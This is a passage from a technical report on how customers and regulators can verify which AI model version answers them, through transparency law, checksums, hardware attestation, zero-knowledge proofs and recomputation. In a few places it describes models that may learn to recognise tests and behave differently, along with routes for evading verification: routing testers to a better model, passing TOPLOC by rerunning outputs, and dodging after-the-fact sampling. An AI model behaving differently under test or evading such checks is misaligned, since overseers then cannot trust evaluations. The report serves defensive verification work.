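California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The report includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks.

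The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a modification is large enough to require a report. A developer could set a high threshold and still comply, although anyone can read and criticise its rule. The reports don't have to include a hash or a snapshot name, so even a complete set might not show which version a customer was using on a given day.

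In China, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must register their algorithms and report changes to the registered information within ten working days. The registration describes the service and the type of algorithm, so a provider may not have to report replacing the model's weights.

US medical device law has an exception similar to the EU's for planned changes. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a plan for future software changes along with the device, and can then make those changes without a new application. If the clinic software counts as a medical device, its maker would have to consider whether a new version of GPT-5.4 fits its plan, and it can do that only if it knows the version has changed.

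### How regulators check vehicle software

Car regulators already use identifiers and checksums to match the software in a vehicle to the software that was approved. UN Regulation 156, which the EU and many other countries apply, covers software updates for vehicles. It lets a manufacturer assign an identification number, called an RXSWIN, to the software relevant to a particular approval, such as the one for brakes. Inspectors can read the number through the car's standard diagnostic port.

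For each RXSWIN, the manufacturer must keep a register of all relevant software versions before and after every update. Authorities can audit the register, which includes "integrity validation data" such as hashes or checksums. The RXSWIN has to change only if an update requires a new or extended approval. If a manufacturer corrects a spelling mistake in the brake software's error messages, it records the new version and hash in the register but keeps the same RXSWIN. If it changes how the brakes work and needs a new approval, it must also change the RXSWIN.

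AI regulators could copy this arrangement. The system card would have an approval number that changed only with a legally significant update, and a linked register would list the hash of every version. Customers could check the number for significant updates, and auditors could look up the details in the register. The provider would still initially decide which updates were significant, but it would have to record the minor ones too.

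California checks the software in individual cars. Its rules for on-board diagnostics require the engine computer to calculate a calibration verification number, a checksum of the software and settings that affect emissions. During a Smog Check, the state's emissions inspection, the testing equipment reads this number and compares it with known values. Since July 2021, cars have failed unless their software is the manufacturer's or a modified version the state has approved.

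This check catches many owners who install software that increases power at the expense of emissions, but it is much weaker than a SHA-256 hash. The number usually has 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values, so an ordinary computer can search for modified software that produces the same number. The search might not even be necessary, because the car's own computer reports the number and altered software could return the original value. A customer who relies on the model name in an API response has the same problem, because the provider's own system reports the name.

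### What a matching checksum would have shown about Volkswagen

On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of cheating in emissions tests. Its notice of violation describes software that used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect when the car was being tested. During a test, the software ran the emissions controls in full. On the road, it made them less effective, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 482,000 cars in the United States had this software.

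A checksum would not have exposed Volkswagen's fraud, because the test cars and the cars it sold had the same software, including the instructions for cheating. The checksums would have matched, correctly showing that customers had the tested software, but the test results would still have been useless as a guide to emissions on the road.

An AI provider could cheat in the same way. It could add a routing rule that sends requests from known testers to a better model, and include the rule in its system manifest from the first day. The root hash would be the same for testers and customers. Even without such a rule, a model could behave differently in tests if it had learned to recognise them. An auditor could find the routing rule by reading the file behind its hash, but nobody can yet reliably detect this learned behaviour by inspecting the weights.

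Volkswagen also misled regulators about an update. According to the statement of facts in its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company installed new software in existing cars from 2014 and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement, but the update also used the steering wheel's angle to recognise tests more accurately. A checksum record would have shown a new version with an official explanation, as it would for an honest repair.

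Researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads, and found that two Volkswagen models emitted far more than they did in the laboratory. California's regulator then tested cars with the new software and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the cheating only after the EPA and California refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

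## Hardware attestation of the weights a server loads

The sixth premise is that the hashed model is the one that answers customers. Logs and anchors can't establish this if the provider reports false hashes. Hardware attestation makes false reports much harder, because the machine's processor signs a statement of what the machine loaded at startup, using a key the provider doesn't have.

### How a client checks a server

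Attestation takes place in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. For AI models, the enclave is often a whole virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so even the people who run the computer can't read it.

Tinfoil is a company that runs openly available models in enclaves. According to Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture*, the check works like this:

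1. Tinfoil publishes the software for the enclave and the measurement it should produce. A measurement is a hash, or a set of hashes, of what a machine starts with. Tinfoil also enters the expected measurement in Sigstore's public log.
2. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the firmware (the first code to run), the core of the operating system and its settings.
3. The processor signs the result. The signed report also includes a public key that the enclave has just generated.
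4. The customer's software, the client, checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the published one.
5. The client confirms that its encrypted connection uses the public key in the report. Without this step, an ordinary server could pass on a genuine report from an enclave and then answer the customer itself.

A server could also replay an old report. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a system in which the client can prevent this by sending a new random number that the server must include in its evidence.

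### Measuring weights that load later

The basic measurement doesn't cover the weights, because the machine reads them from disk after it has started. A machine could therefore produce the same measurement whether it loads the March weights or the September weights.

Tinfoil (2026) solves this with Modelwrap, a design it published in February and updated in June. The processor doesn't hash the weights itself. It measures their expected hash, along with the software that will check them against it:

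1. Modelwrap downloads a model from Hugging Face at a specified commit, checks the files and packs them into a read-only disk image. Anyone who repeats the process gets an identical image.
2. It computes a Merkle root over the image in blocks of 4,096 bytes, using SHA-256.
3. Tinfoil puts the root in the kernel command line, a line of settings that the core of the operating system receives when it starts. The processor includes this line in its measurement.
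4. Later, the serving software reads the weights from the disk. A part of Linux called dm-verity intercepts each read, hashes the block and checks it against the root. If even one bit is wrong, the serving software gets an error instead of the data.

Suppose Tinfoil wanted to replace a model with a cheaper one. If it changed the disk but not the root, the new weights would fail to load. If it also changed the root, the measurement would change, and clients would refuse to connect until Tinfoil published the new measurement in the public log.

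Tinfoil has since added a link to this chain. The root is now in a configuration file, and the kernel command line contains the SHA-256 hash of that file. The file also lists the serving software and the version of the virtual machine, so it resembles the manifest of a whole deployed system. If the provider fixes a security hole in the serving software, the measurement changes but the root of the weights in the public file does not, so customers can see that they still have the same model.

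A signature on the weight files would offer less protection than dm-verity, which checks the data as the server reads it. The server would check the signature once, and somebody who controlled the host machine could alter the disk after the check but before the weights loaded. Android phones have used dm-verity since 2013 to detect changes to their system software.

A Modelwrap root can change even when the weights don't. In the July version of Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), the root depends partly on a value derived from the model's name and commit. Editing only the model card creates a new commit, so an image made from that commit has a different root. A Modelwrap root also can't match a manifest hash or tensor hash of the same model, so a provider that has anchored one of those should anchor the root as well.

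### What verification costs

Tinfoil measured the cost on its own machines:

| Model | Size | Time to build the image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

The provider builds each image only once. The Merkle tree adds about 0.8% to its size.

Verification with dm-verity mainly slows a server down when it loads a model for the first time. Reading the files from a fast disk took about 80% longer with verification, so a one-minute load would take nearly two minutes. Tinfoil expects a newer version of Linux to make these reads roughly 35% faster. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity doesn't slow down answers.

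Running the GPU in its protected mode also slows it down. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports up to 98% of normal speed in the company's own tests. The slowdown is greater when the processor sends work to the GPU in many small pieces, because each piece adds some delay.

### After the weights have loaded

dm-verity checks only what the server reads from that disk. It can't detect a later change in memory, such as rounding the weights to a lower precision. The instruction to do this would have to be somewhere in the measured software or its settings, so an auditor could find it.

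Some serving software can also replace the weights of a running model. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, mentions that the open-source serving program SGLang has a function for updating weights. New weights received over the network would bypass dm-verity, so an auditor needs to confirm that the measured settings disable such functions or restrict who can use them.

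### Checking for the March version

A successful check may show only that the provider published the version in use, not that the customer tested that version. Tinfoil's customers normally connect to a router, which runs in its own enclave and passes each request to another enclave that holds the model. The client verifies the router, and the router verifies the model's enclave.

The router's measured software specifies which public repository belongs to each model, but it accepts the latest release in that repository. If Tinfoil released a version with different weights there, the router would start using it, and a client that checked only the router would report no problem. The model name would work like an alias, although the public log would record the change.

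Customers can work around this because the router also publishes the release and expected measurement for every model it serves. The firm that makes software for clinics could save these values in March and compare them each time it connects. If they changed, it could check the new release's configuration file to see whether the root of the weights had also changed.

The check also has to cover every machine that handles a request. If only the first machine is in an enclave, it could pass the request to an ordinary server running any model. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests several providers every day, could not automatically confirm the connection from the first machine to the model's enclave for four NEAR AI models. A stricter client program solved this by checking the model's enclave directly.

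That client program also caught a real substitution on May 5, 2026, when it requested DeepSeek-V3.1 and the service silently switched to Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model from another developer. The program detected the switch by comparing the requested model name with the one the service reported. This check would have missed a switch between two versions with the same name, which the client would have needed a hash to detect.

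A customer who knows that an answer came over a connection to a verified enclave may have trouble proving it to anyone else later, because an ordinary encrypted connection doesn't leave a signature on the answer that a court could check. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif suggests giving each deployment a key for signing its answers and linking that key to the model's name, the hash of its weights and the hardware attestation. The proposal is an individual's draft and has not been adopted as a standard.

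### Secret weights

For a public model, anyone can download the files, run Modelwrap and compare the root with the one in the attested configuration. Customers can't do this if the company keeps its weights secret, but the root still works as a commitment to those weights. If customers see the same root in September as in March, the server loaded the same weights both times.

The company that hosts the enclave doesn't need to see the weights either. The developer can encrypt the disk image and give the key only to an enclave that has passed attestation.

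Customers can't tell from a constant root what the weights are or how well they performed in tests. If an evaluator signed a statement listing the root beside the test results, customers would have evidence for the fourth and sixth premises without receiving the weights.

### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

The largest AI companies have developed enclaves mainly to keep data secret. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) described a design that would protect both users' data and the company's weights. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a small program called a trusted loader. The loader's machine must prove to a key server that it is running the approved code before the server releases the decryption key. The loader then decrypts the weights and passes them to the chips that run the model.

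This alone doesn't show which model is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the accompanying white paper, recommends a loader that doesn't depend on the model's weights or architecture, so the same program can serve many models. The loader's measurement would then be the same whether it loaded the March or September weights. Anthropic could identify the weights by including their root in the measured settings, as Tinfoil does.

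Anthropic also plans to keep most of its serving software outside the protected part, so that engineers can update it often without putting secrets at risk. However, changes to this software could still affect the model's answers.

Anthropic described the work as early when it published the design, and did not want to predict which features might result. A year later, *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a competing open design, noted that the white paper gave only a high-level overview and no implementation that others could deploy.

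A separate project at Anthropic is closer to what customers need to check documentation. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting co-hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI in May, notes that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a specific set of weights. According to the report, proving which version is running is technically feasible and commercially useful. Such proof would also help developers detect an employee or intruder who tampered with a model.

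### Deployments by other large providers

Cohere has gone further than Anthropic's published design. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that in September the company introduced enclaves for its Model Vault service, which gives each customer a separate deployment. Cohere publishes the expected measurements as signed releases, and each answer comes with an attestation certificate that the customer's software can check.

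Cohere's measurements cover the firmware, the core of the operating system, the "inference workload", the rules for running it and the GPU's software. The weights aren't listed, but they may be part of the workload if Cohere packages them together, which its documentation doesn't specify. After a successful check, a customer therefore knows that Cohere's approved software is running, but can't tell from the documentation whether new weights would change the measurement.

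OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of business customers on November 25, 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service runs in "attested confidential environments" and has no date for general release. OpenAI had not disclosed the technical details at that point, according to *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

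| Company | Stage | Expected measurements | Do they identify the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | In use | Published | Yes |
| Cohere | In use since September 2026 | Published | Not specified |
| OpenAI | Test with a few customers since November 2026 | Not disclosed at the start of the test | Not disclosed at the start of the test |
| Anthropic | Research design from June 2025 | None in the published design | Not with a general-purpose loader alone |

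The post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* lists Apple, Google and Meta as other large companies that already use similar systems. But using enclaves doesn't necessarily let outsiders check anything. *OpenPcc* describes the assurances of Google's Private AI Compute as hard to verify, because Google has released neither the source code nor the compiled program for inspection.

### Trust in the chip maker

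Attestation replaces some of the customer's trust in the provider with trust in the companies that design and make the chips. NVIDIA builds a secret signing key into each GPU during manufacturing and designs the chip so that software cannot read it. Someone who obtained the key could sign a false measurement. A flaw in the chip's design, or a deliberate change to the hardware before delivery, could have the same effect.

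The usual reply is that the chip maker has little to gain from helping an AI company swap models, and would risk its reputation with every other customer. This argument is persuasive for a clinic's software, but less so for a government that distrusts another country's chip industry. It also doesn't apply when the chip maker and AI provider are the same company.

Researchers have published physical attacks on enclaves, which matter here because a provider that runs its own data centre has physical access to the machines.

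Signatures on attestation reports, like those on timestamps, can become insecure with age. Anyone who keeps a report as evidence should therefore timestamp it while its signature is still secure.

### Auditing the measured software

A measurement shows which software is running, but not what that software does. For example, a routing rule that favours known testers would pass every attestation, so somebody has to read the source code.

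The reader must also know that the running program came from that source code. For this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, which lets an auditor compile the published code and check that the result is identical to the provider's file. Tinfoil uses a reproducible build for its virtual machine. If only the provider can build the program, customers can't rule out that it contains a function missing from the published code.

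Miller found only one professional audit of the software behind several enclave-based providers, and notes that volunteers have done most of the checking. Four volunteer reviews of one service missed the same flaw. Providers have also had break-ins because software inside an enclave was faulty or a server was left in a mode meant for developers. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* excludes application flaws from the threats its design covers.

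The registry judged Tinfoil favourably after manually auditing the settings that the company controls, but the registry's automatic checks returned no complete result for any Tinfoil model at the time. An automatic check can confirm a hash in seconds, but a person or a capable AI still needs much longer to judge what the hashed software does.

An old release with a known flaw still produces a genuine attestation, so the client has to refuse that release. Keeping the weights separate from the rest of the software lets a customer insist on the March weights and still accept the latest security fixes.

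### Machines that do not attest

An attestation covers only the machine that produced it. A provider could run 60 servers in enclaves and 40 without them, and show auditors only the first group. Customers can protect themselves with client software that refuses to send requests to servers that fail the check. But many customers won't check, so a regulator who wants to know what every customer received can't rely on this. The regulator would need evidence from every server, or a comparison of the attested servers' capacity with the total traffic.

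Hardware differences make full coverage difficult. Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) reports that Google's TPUs don't yet support this kind of protection. Anthropic's trusted loader partly works around this by running in a protected machine next to a chip that may have no protection of its own. But this makes the link to the chip weaker, and Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers for physical security.

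Model size is another limit. NVIDIA's protected mode can connect up to eight of its recent GPUs, which is enough for many open models. But *AViD Workshop 2026* considers current systems generally unsuitable for running the most powerful models at scale, because their weights take up several terabytes of memory. For now, attestation of the weights is most practical for open models of moderate size, whose files customers could already download and hash. Proofs that don't need trusted hardware would avoid the dependence on particular chips but require much more computation.

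## Proofs and recomputation of individual answers

Attestation shows which weights a server loaded, provided the customer trusts the chip maker. Provable inference verifies a single answer and doesn't require that trust. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, then attaches a mathematical proof to an answer, showing that the committed model produced it. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the answer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

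Recomputation is simpler than a proof and takes much less computation. A checker who has the weights runs the same request again and compares the results. But this means someone other than the provider needs access to the weights.

### How a proof can be easier to check than the calculation

A large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. A proof is useful only if a customer can check it with far less work than running the model. In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that shows how to do this for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation.

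Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. If each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can choose a list r of 1,000 random numbers, each between 1 and a million, then multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times r. The whole check takes three million multiplications. The two results always match if C is correct, but if any number in C is wrong, the chance of a match is at most one in a million, because the provider had to fix C before it knew r.

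Proofs of inference also depend on random questions, but they have to cover every layer of the model, keep the weights secret and work without a checker online to ask the questions. The provider's software can replace the checker by hashing everything it has fixed so far and using the result as the next question. If the provider altered a number to suit the question, the hash, and therefore the question, would change.

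The finished proof, called a zkSNARK, is a file that anyone can check later. The "zk" stands for "zero-knowledge", which means the proof reveals nothing about the secret data except that the claim is true.

### FlashProve

Anthropic had committed to building a prototype of provable inference, and on November 2, 2026 it published an open-source one called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons customers might need it: a routing service could secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could alter the text on its way to the user. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic also wants outside evaluators to be able to confirm that the model they test is the one the public gets, which is the sixth premise.

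FlashProve works in four steps:

1. The provider computes a commitment to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes and is enough for about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to repeat it.
2. The customer downloads a 6.5 MB file that belongs to the commitment.
3. The provider answers a request. Afterwards, a GPU computes a proof for the finished text.
4. The customer downloads the proof, which is about 19 MB, and checks it on an ordinary processor. This takes 17 seconds with 24 threads (parallel strands of work) or 21 seconds with one.

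Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for any one token. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that the work of proving grows with the number of parameters used per token. FlashProve also moves the weights through the GPU a piece at a time, so a single H100, an NVIDIA GPU with 80 GB of memory, is enough for a model too large to fit in that memory.

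The H100 proves about 111 tokens a second when it handles 24 requests together, and a batch of full-length requests takes nearly four minutes. For a customer who needs a proof sooner, the provider could prove one request alone in about a minute, but the GPU would then prove only 17 tokens a second, making the proof six times as expensive to produce.

At 111 tokens a second, one GPU would need more than four and a half years to prove 16 million full-length requests, so the 39 minutes are negligible by comparison.

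Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model with the serving program vLLM, or 94 times when vLLM was most heavily loaded. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* adds that this comparison is with the time vLLM takes to process a prompt. Models process prompts faster than they generate answers, so the ratio to the total GPU time for a long answer should be lower. The proofs also need a lot of storage, since a provider that proved a million answers a day would produce 19 TB of proofs for a few gigabytes of text.

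### What FlashProve doesn't cover

A request can have at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, including the question and the answer. The checker also needs to know everything the model read, so a provider that adds a system prompt has to show it to the checker. A long system prompt might not leave room for the question.

FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models and hides their weights but not their architecture. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof could reveal something about the weights. According to Ticong, Anthropic doesn't maintain the code and hasn't announced any plans to use it in its commercial Claude services.

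A proof covers only the tokens the checker selects. Anthropic's main benchmark checked one token of each answer, which would leave a provider free to change the others. Checking every token did not measurably affect speed, so customers have no reason to accept a proof that covers only some of them.

The customer also has to trust the program that checks the proof. FlashProve includes two such programs. The slower one is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and Anthropic has proved that it accepts only claims covered by the security theorem. The faster one is written in C++ and has no such guarantee, but it agreed with the Lean program on every test proof. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code match one another.

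The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified either. This is a greater risk for the provider than for customers, because a fault in the program could leak information about the weights, while a sound checker would reject a false proof whatever program made it.

### How quickly the cost has fallen

Only a few years ago, proofs for large models were too slow to be useful. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, put the usual overhead at 100 to 10,000 times the original calculation. Their example is zkLLM, a 2024 system that needed roughly a quarter of an hour for each pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. They calculate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days. That estimate is probably too high because it assumes a separate proof for each token, whereas a system can prove all the tokens of a finished text together, as FlashProve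 does.

The figures below come from Infobae and from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*:

| System | Model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| A preprint from 2025 | Llama 3 8B | 150 seconds per token on one processor core |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| Attestable, August 2026 | A different model | 53 to 77 tokens a second |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | About 110 tokens a second |

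VerInf and FlashProve are the easiest to compare because Anthropic gives figures for both on the same model. FlashProve needs about nine seconds of GPU time for 1,000 tokens, which makes it more than 5,000 times faster than VerInf. Attestable, a start-up, hasn't published its code, but its system accepts 16,000 tokens, about 16 times as many as FlashProve, so FlashProve's shorter limit is probably not a lasting obstacle. Both systems use whole-number arithmetic for matrix multiplications, which creates a problem that faster hardware won't solve.

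### Why ordinary answers fail the exact check

Anthropic compared 192 stored answers from ordinary serving software with the version of the model that FlashProve can prove. The researchers checked whether each token in an answer was the one to which FlashProve's version gave the highest probability. Ticong reports that none of the 192 answers passed at every position. The researchers scored the answers but did not generate full proofs for them.

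The main reason is rounding. Ordinary serving software uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and does the same after adding the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Proof systems use whole numbers because exact arithmetic is much easier to prove, and with whole numbers the sum is 1,008 in either order.

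FlashProve therefore runs an integer version of the model, whose internal values differ slightly from those of the floating-point version. The two versions usually produce the same token. But if the floating-point version gives "may" a slightly higher score than "might", the integer version could score "might" higher, and the check would fail at that position.

Even rare disagreements make most answers fail. If the two versions had a 99% chance of agreeing on each token, independently of the others, they would have only about a 0.7% chance (0.99<sup>500</sup>) of agreeing on all 500 tokens of an answer. Only one or two of 192 such answers would pass. Many services also pick tokens partly at random to make answers more varied, and the exact check rejects any token that isn't the model's first choice.

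A failed check therefore doesn't show that the provider used another model. To avoid false alarms, the provider would have to serve the integer version and always pick the most likely token. FlashProve also offers a looser check, which accepts other tokens within set limits. Answers that the committed model produced on ordinary software could then pass, but so could some text from a different model, if each token was likely enough under the committed model. How much the looser check proves depends on those limits, so the customer should ask to see them.

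### Recomputing a sample of answers

A checker who has the weights does not need a proof. The checker can run the question and the finished answer through the model and compare the resulting calculations with the provider's. A model generates one token at a time but can process a whole text in one pass, so checking an answer takes much less time than generating it. According to Ong and colleagues, the check can be up to 100 times faster.

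The results often differ in the last digits, again because of rounding. If a checker has to tolerate small differences, a dishonest provider can hide small changes among them. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences are rarely random. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran models from several developers on different NVIDIA GPUs with unmodified serving software. Repeated runs matched down to the last bit if five things were the same:

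- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format that the server uses
- the way the software splits the model between GPUs
- the versions of the software
- the batch size, which is the number of requests that the GPU processes together

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. A busy server combines requests from several customers, and the number of requests affects how the GPU divides the work and the order in which it adds the results. The content of the other customers' requests makes no difference, so a provider would have to record only one extra number, the batch size, for each step. Changes in batch size may explain why OpenAI's demonstration with a fixed seed and an unchanged fingerprint still produced four different texts.

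The exception is software that adds partial results in whatever order they become ready. Cankaya found this only in certain programs for weights stored as whole numbers. Qwen 3 8B gave the same results every time with one program for such weights, but its results varied between runs with another, so a provider that wants its answers to be checkable can choose software that gives repeatable results. DeepSeek has gone further with its V4 models, whose software gives the same results for any batch size.

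A checker doesn't need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four NVIDIA GPUs. In one test on part of the small model Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program doesn't yet support the mixture-of-experts design that most of the largest models use, and Cankaya tested only NVIDIA hardware. Someone would have to do the same work for the other chips that run Claude.

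The provider can store only a hash of the model's internal state at the last layer and last token, which depends on nearly everything the model calculated before. If a checker recomputes the same hash, the weights, input and software were almost certainly the recorded ones. To confirm that the model also wrote the answer, the checker has to repeat the choice of each token with the same settings and random numbers that the provider used.

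A match doesn't mean the software worked properly. If a checker had rerun requests from August 2025 with the faulty code Anthropic was running on its TPUs, the check could have reproduced the same bad answers and passed them.

### How many answers to check

The checker needs to test only a sample of the answers. Suppose another model wrote a share p of all answers, and the checker picks k answers at random. The chance that all k are genuine is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one that isn't is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The total number of answers doesn't matter, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

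| Share of answers from another model | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

Cankaya estimates how many processors are needed to check 3,200 requests a day, each with 6,000 tokens, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Three powerful server processors could do the basic arithmetic, but imitating the GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as many. About 30 processors would be a trivial expense for a large provider or a regulator.

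The last row of the table shows that sampling works poorly against a provider that targets very few people. If the provider gave one clinic a different model and everyone else the right one, a regulator's random sample would almost certainly miss the substitution, so the clinic would need checks on the answers it receives.

### Comparing compact records with TOPLOC

Exact recomputation requires detailed records of the provider's hardware and software. TOPLOC, a method from the company Prime Intellect, tolerates differences in both. It is meant to check companies that host open models, whose weights any checker can download.

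Ong and colleagues noticed that rounding mostly affects small values. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers can leave a result that is almost entirely rounding error, while large values stay nearly the same on different machines. For every 32 tokens, TOPLOC therefore keeps only the 128 largest values from the model's last internal state. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial, a formula from which the checker can recover each value and compare it with their own. The record takes up 258 bytes, with two for each coefficient and two for a number needed to read them. Storing the complete states for the same 32 tokens would take 262 KB with Llama 3.1 8B.

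The checker runs the text through the model, finds the largest values and compares them with the record. The answer passes if the differences stay within fixed limits.

In tests with thousands of answers, TOPLOC made no mistakes. It told four models apart, and it accepted genuine answers even when the provider and the checker used different GPUs. It also detected every hidden change to the prompt, including an instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement to users who asked about health.

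TOPLOC is less reliable when a provider lowers numerical precision. It could distinguish 32-bit from 16-bit calculations, but the difference between 16-bit and 8-bit was small enough that a checker might need the same hardware as the provider to detect it. Providers have good reason to make this change, since 8-bit numbers need half the memory of 16-bit numbers.

The check also has a more serious gap. A provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model and then run the advertised model over it once. The record would contain genuine values from the advertised model, so the check would pass. FlashProve's exact check would catch this at the first token where the two models' outputs differed.

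### Fixing the record before the check

Sampling works only if the provider can't tell which answers somebody will check. A provider that knew in advance could send those requests to the advertised model and all others to a cheaper one.

A provider can evade a check that requests evidence only after the answer is delivered. In SVIP, another method from 2024, the checker asks for a short value calculated from the model's internal state. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, points out that a provider could answer the customer with a cheaper model and run the advertised model only if the checker requests the value. If checkers ask about one answer in 1,000, the provider avoids nearly all the cost of running the advertised model.

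Liu's solution is to make the provider fix its evidence first:

1. For each token, the provider records the 32 strongest features of the model's internal state, as measured by a public tool.
2. It combines these records in a Merkle tree and sends the root along with the answer.
3. The checker then chooses positions in the answer at random.
4. The provider reveals the records for those positions, and the checker confirms that they belong to the root and look like the advertised model's.

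The provider has to send a root with every answer, before it knows whether anyone will check. Liu tested the method on three models with up to 9 billion parameters. It caught all 17 attempts at substitution, including some in which Liu had trained the substitute to imitate the right records. The extra work added about 2% to the running time when the server handled 32 requests together.

A provider could still write every answer with a different model and run the advertised model alongside it just to produce the records. In Liu's tests this cost about 97% as much as honest service, so it would save almost nothing. But a provider that wanted to serve a politically biased version might be willing to pay for both.

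The same rule applies to recomputation and to TOPLOC. The provider should send the hash of its record with each answer, and an auditor should choose the sample later. Sampling would also reduce the GPU time spent on FlashProve. Since FlashProve works on finished texts, a provider could sign every answer and generate proofs only for a random 1% that an auditor selects. Proving would then take less GPU time than vLLM needs to process all the texts, instead of 72 to 94 times as much. For each selected answer, the provider would have to produce a valid proof or admit that it couldn't.

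### Connecting a proof to the documentation

A valid proof shows that the committed weights produced an answer, but not that the documentation describes those weights. Suppose the March model card for the clinic software gives the SHA-256 hash of the weight files. FlashProve computes its commitment by a different method, so the clinic firm can't compare it with that hash.

The commitment may not even cover the same numbers. In Anthropic's test, there were three versions of Maverick:

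| Version | Who made it | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The released weights | Meta | SHA-256 hashes of Meta's files |
| A smaller copy with 4-bit weights | A third party | SHA-256 hashes of the third party's files |
| The version with integer arithmetic | Anthropic | The FlashProve commitment |

Meta's test results don't automatically apply to the other two. Lowering a model's precision can make it worse, and the 192 answers show that the integer version's choices differ at least slightly from those of ordinary software. Someone has to test whether that difference is harmless.

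Customers also need to get the commitment from someone they trust. If it comes only from the company that serves the model, that company could commit to a cheap model, label it as a better one and produce valid proofs. Ticong therefore recommends relying on a party that can vouch for the model's identity.

An auditor with access to the weights could make the connection:

1. Hash the weight files and confirm that the result matches the hash in the documentation.
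2. Convert the files with a published program and compute the commitment from the result.
3. Confirm that this is the commitment customers use.
4. Sign a statement that lists the file hash, the commitment and the hash of the system card.

The second step works only if the program always gives the same result. If the commitment also includes secret random numbers, the provider has to reveal them to the auditor. For an open model, anyone could do all of this without the provider's help. The auditor would have to repeat the work whenever the provider renewed the commitment. Otherwise, a new value after 16 million requests could be mistaken for a new model.

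Recomputation needs fewer steps because the checker can hash the weight files before loading them. If the server uses a lower-precision version, the checker has to use that version too, and the documentation should include its hash.

The provider could avoid the problem by testing the version it commits to and putting the commitment in the card. It could also prove the test results. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) developed a way to show that fixed, secret weights achieved a stated score on a public set of test questions. If the proof of the score and the proof of each customer's answer used the same commitment, customers would know that the tested weights had also produced their answers.

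At FlashProve's speed, this would be practical for some tests. If each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and the model's answer to it fitted within 1,024 tokens, one GPU could generate all the proofs in about 13 hours. The proofs would show only what the model answered, so somebody would still have to mark the answers, and a customer who doubted the score would have to check the marking too.

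## Detecting changes from outputs alone

Hashes, attestation and proofs all require the provider's cooperation. Without it, a customer can still look for changes by sending the same prompts at intervals and testing whether the new answers could have come from the same system as the old ones.

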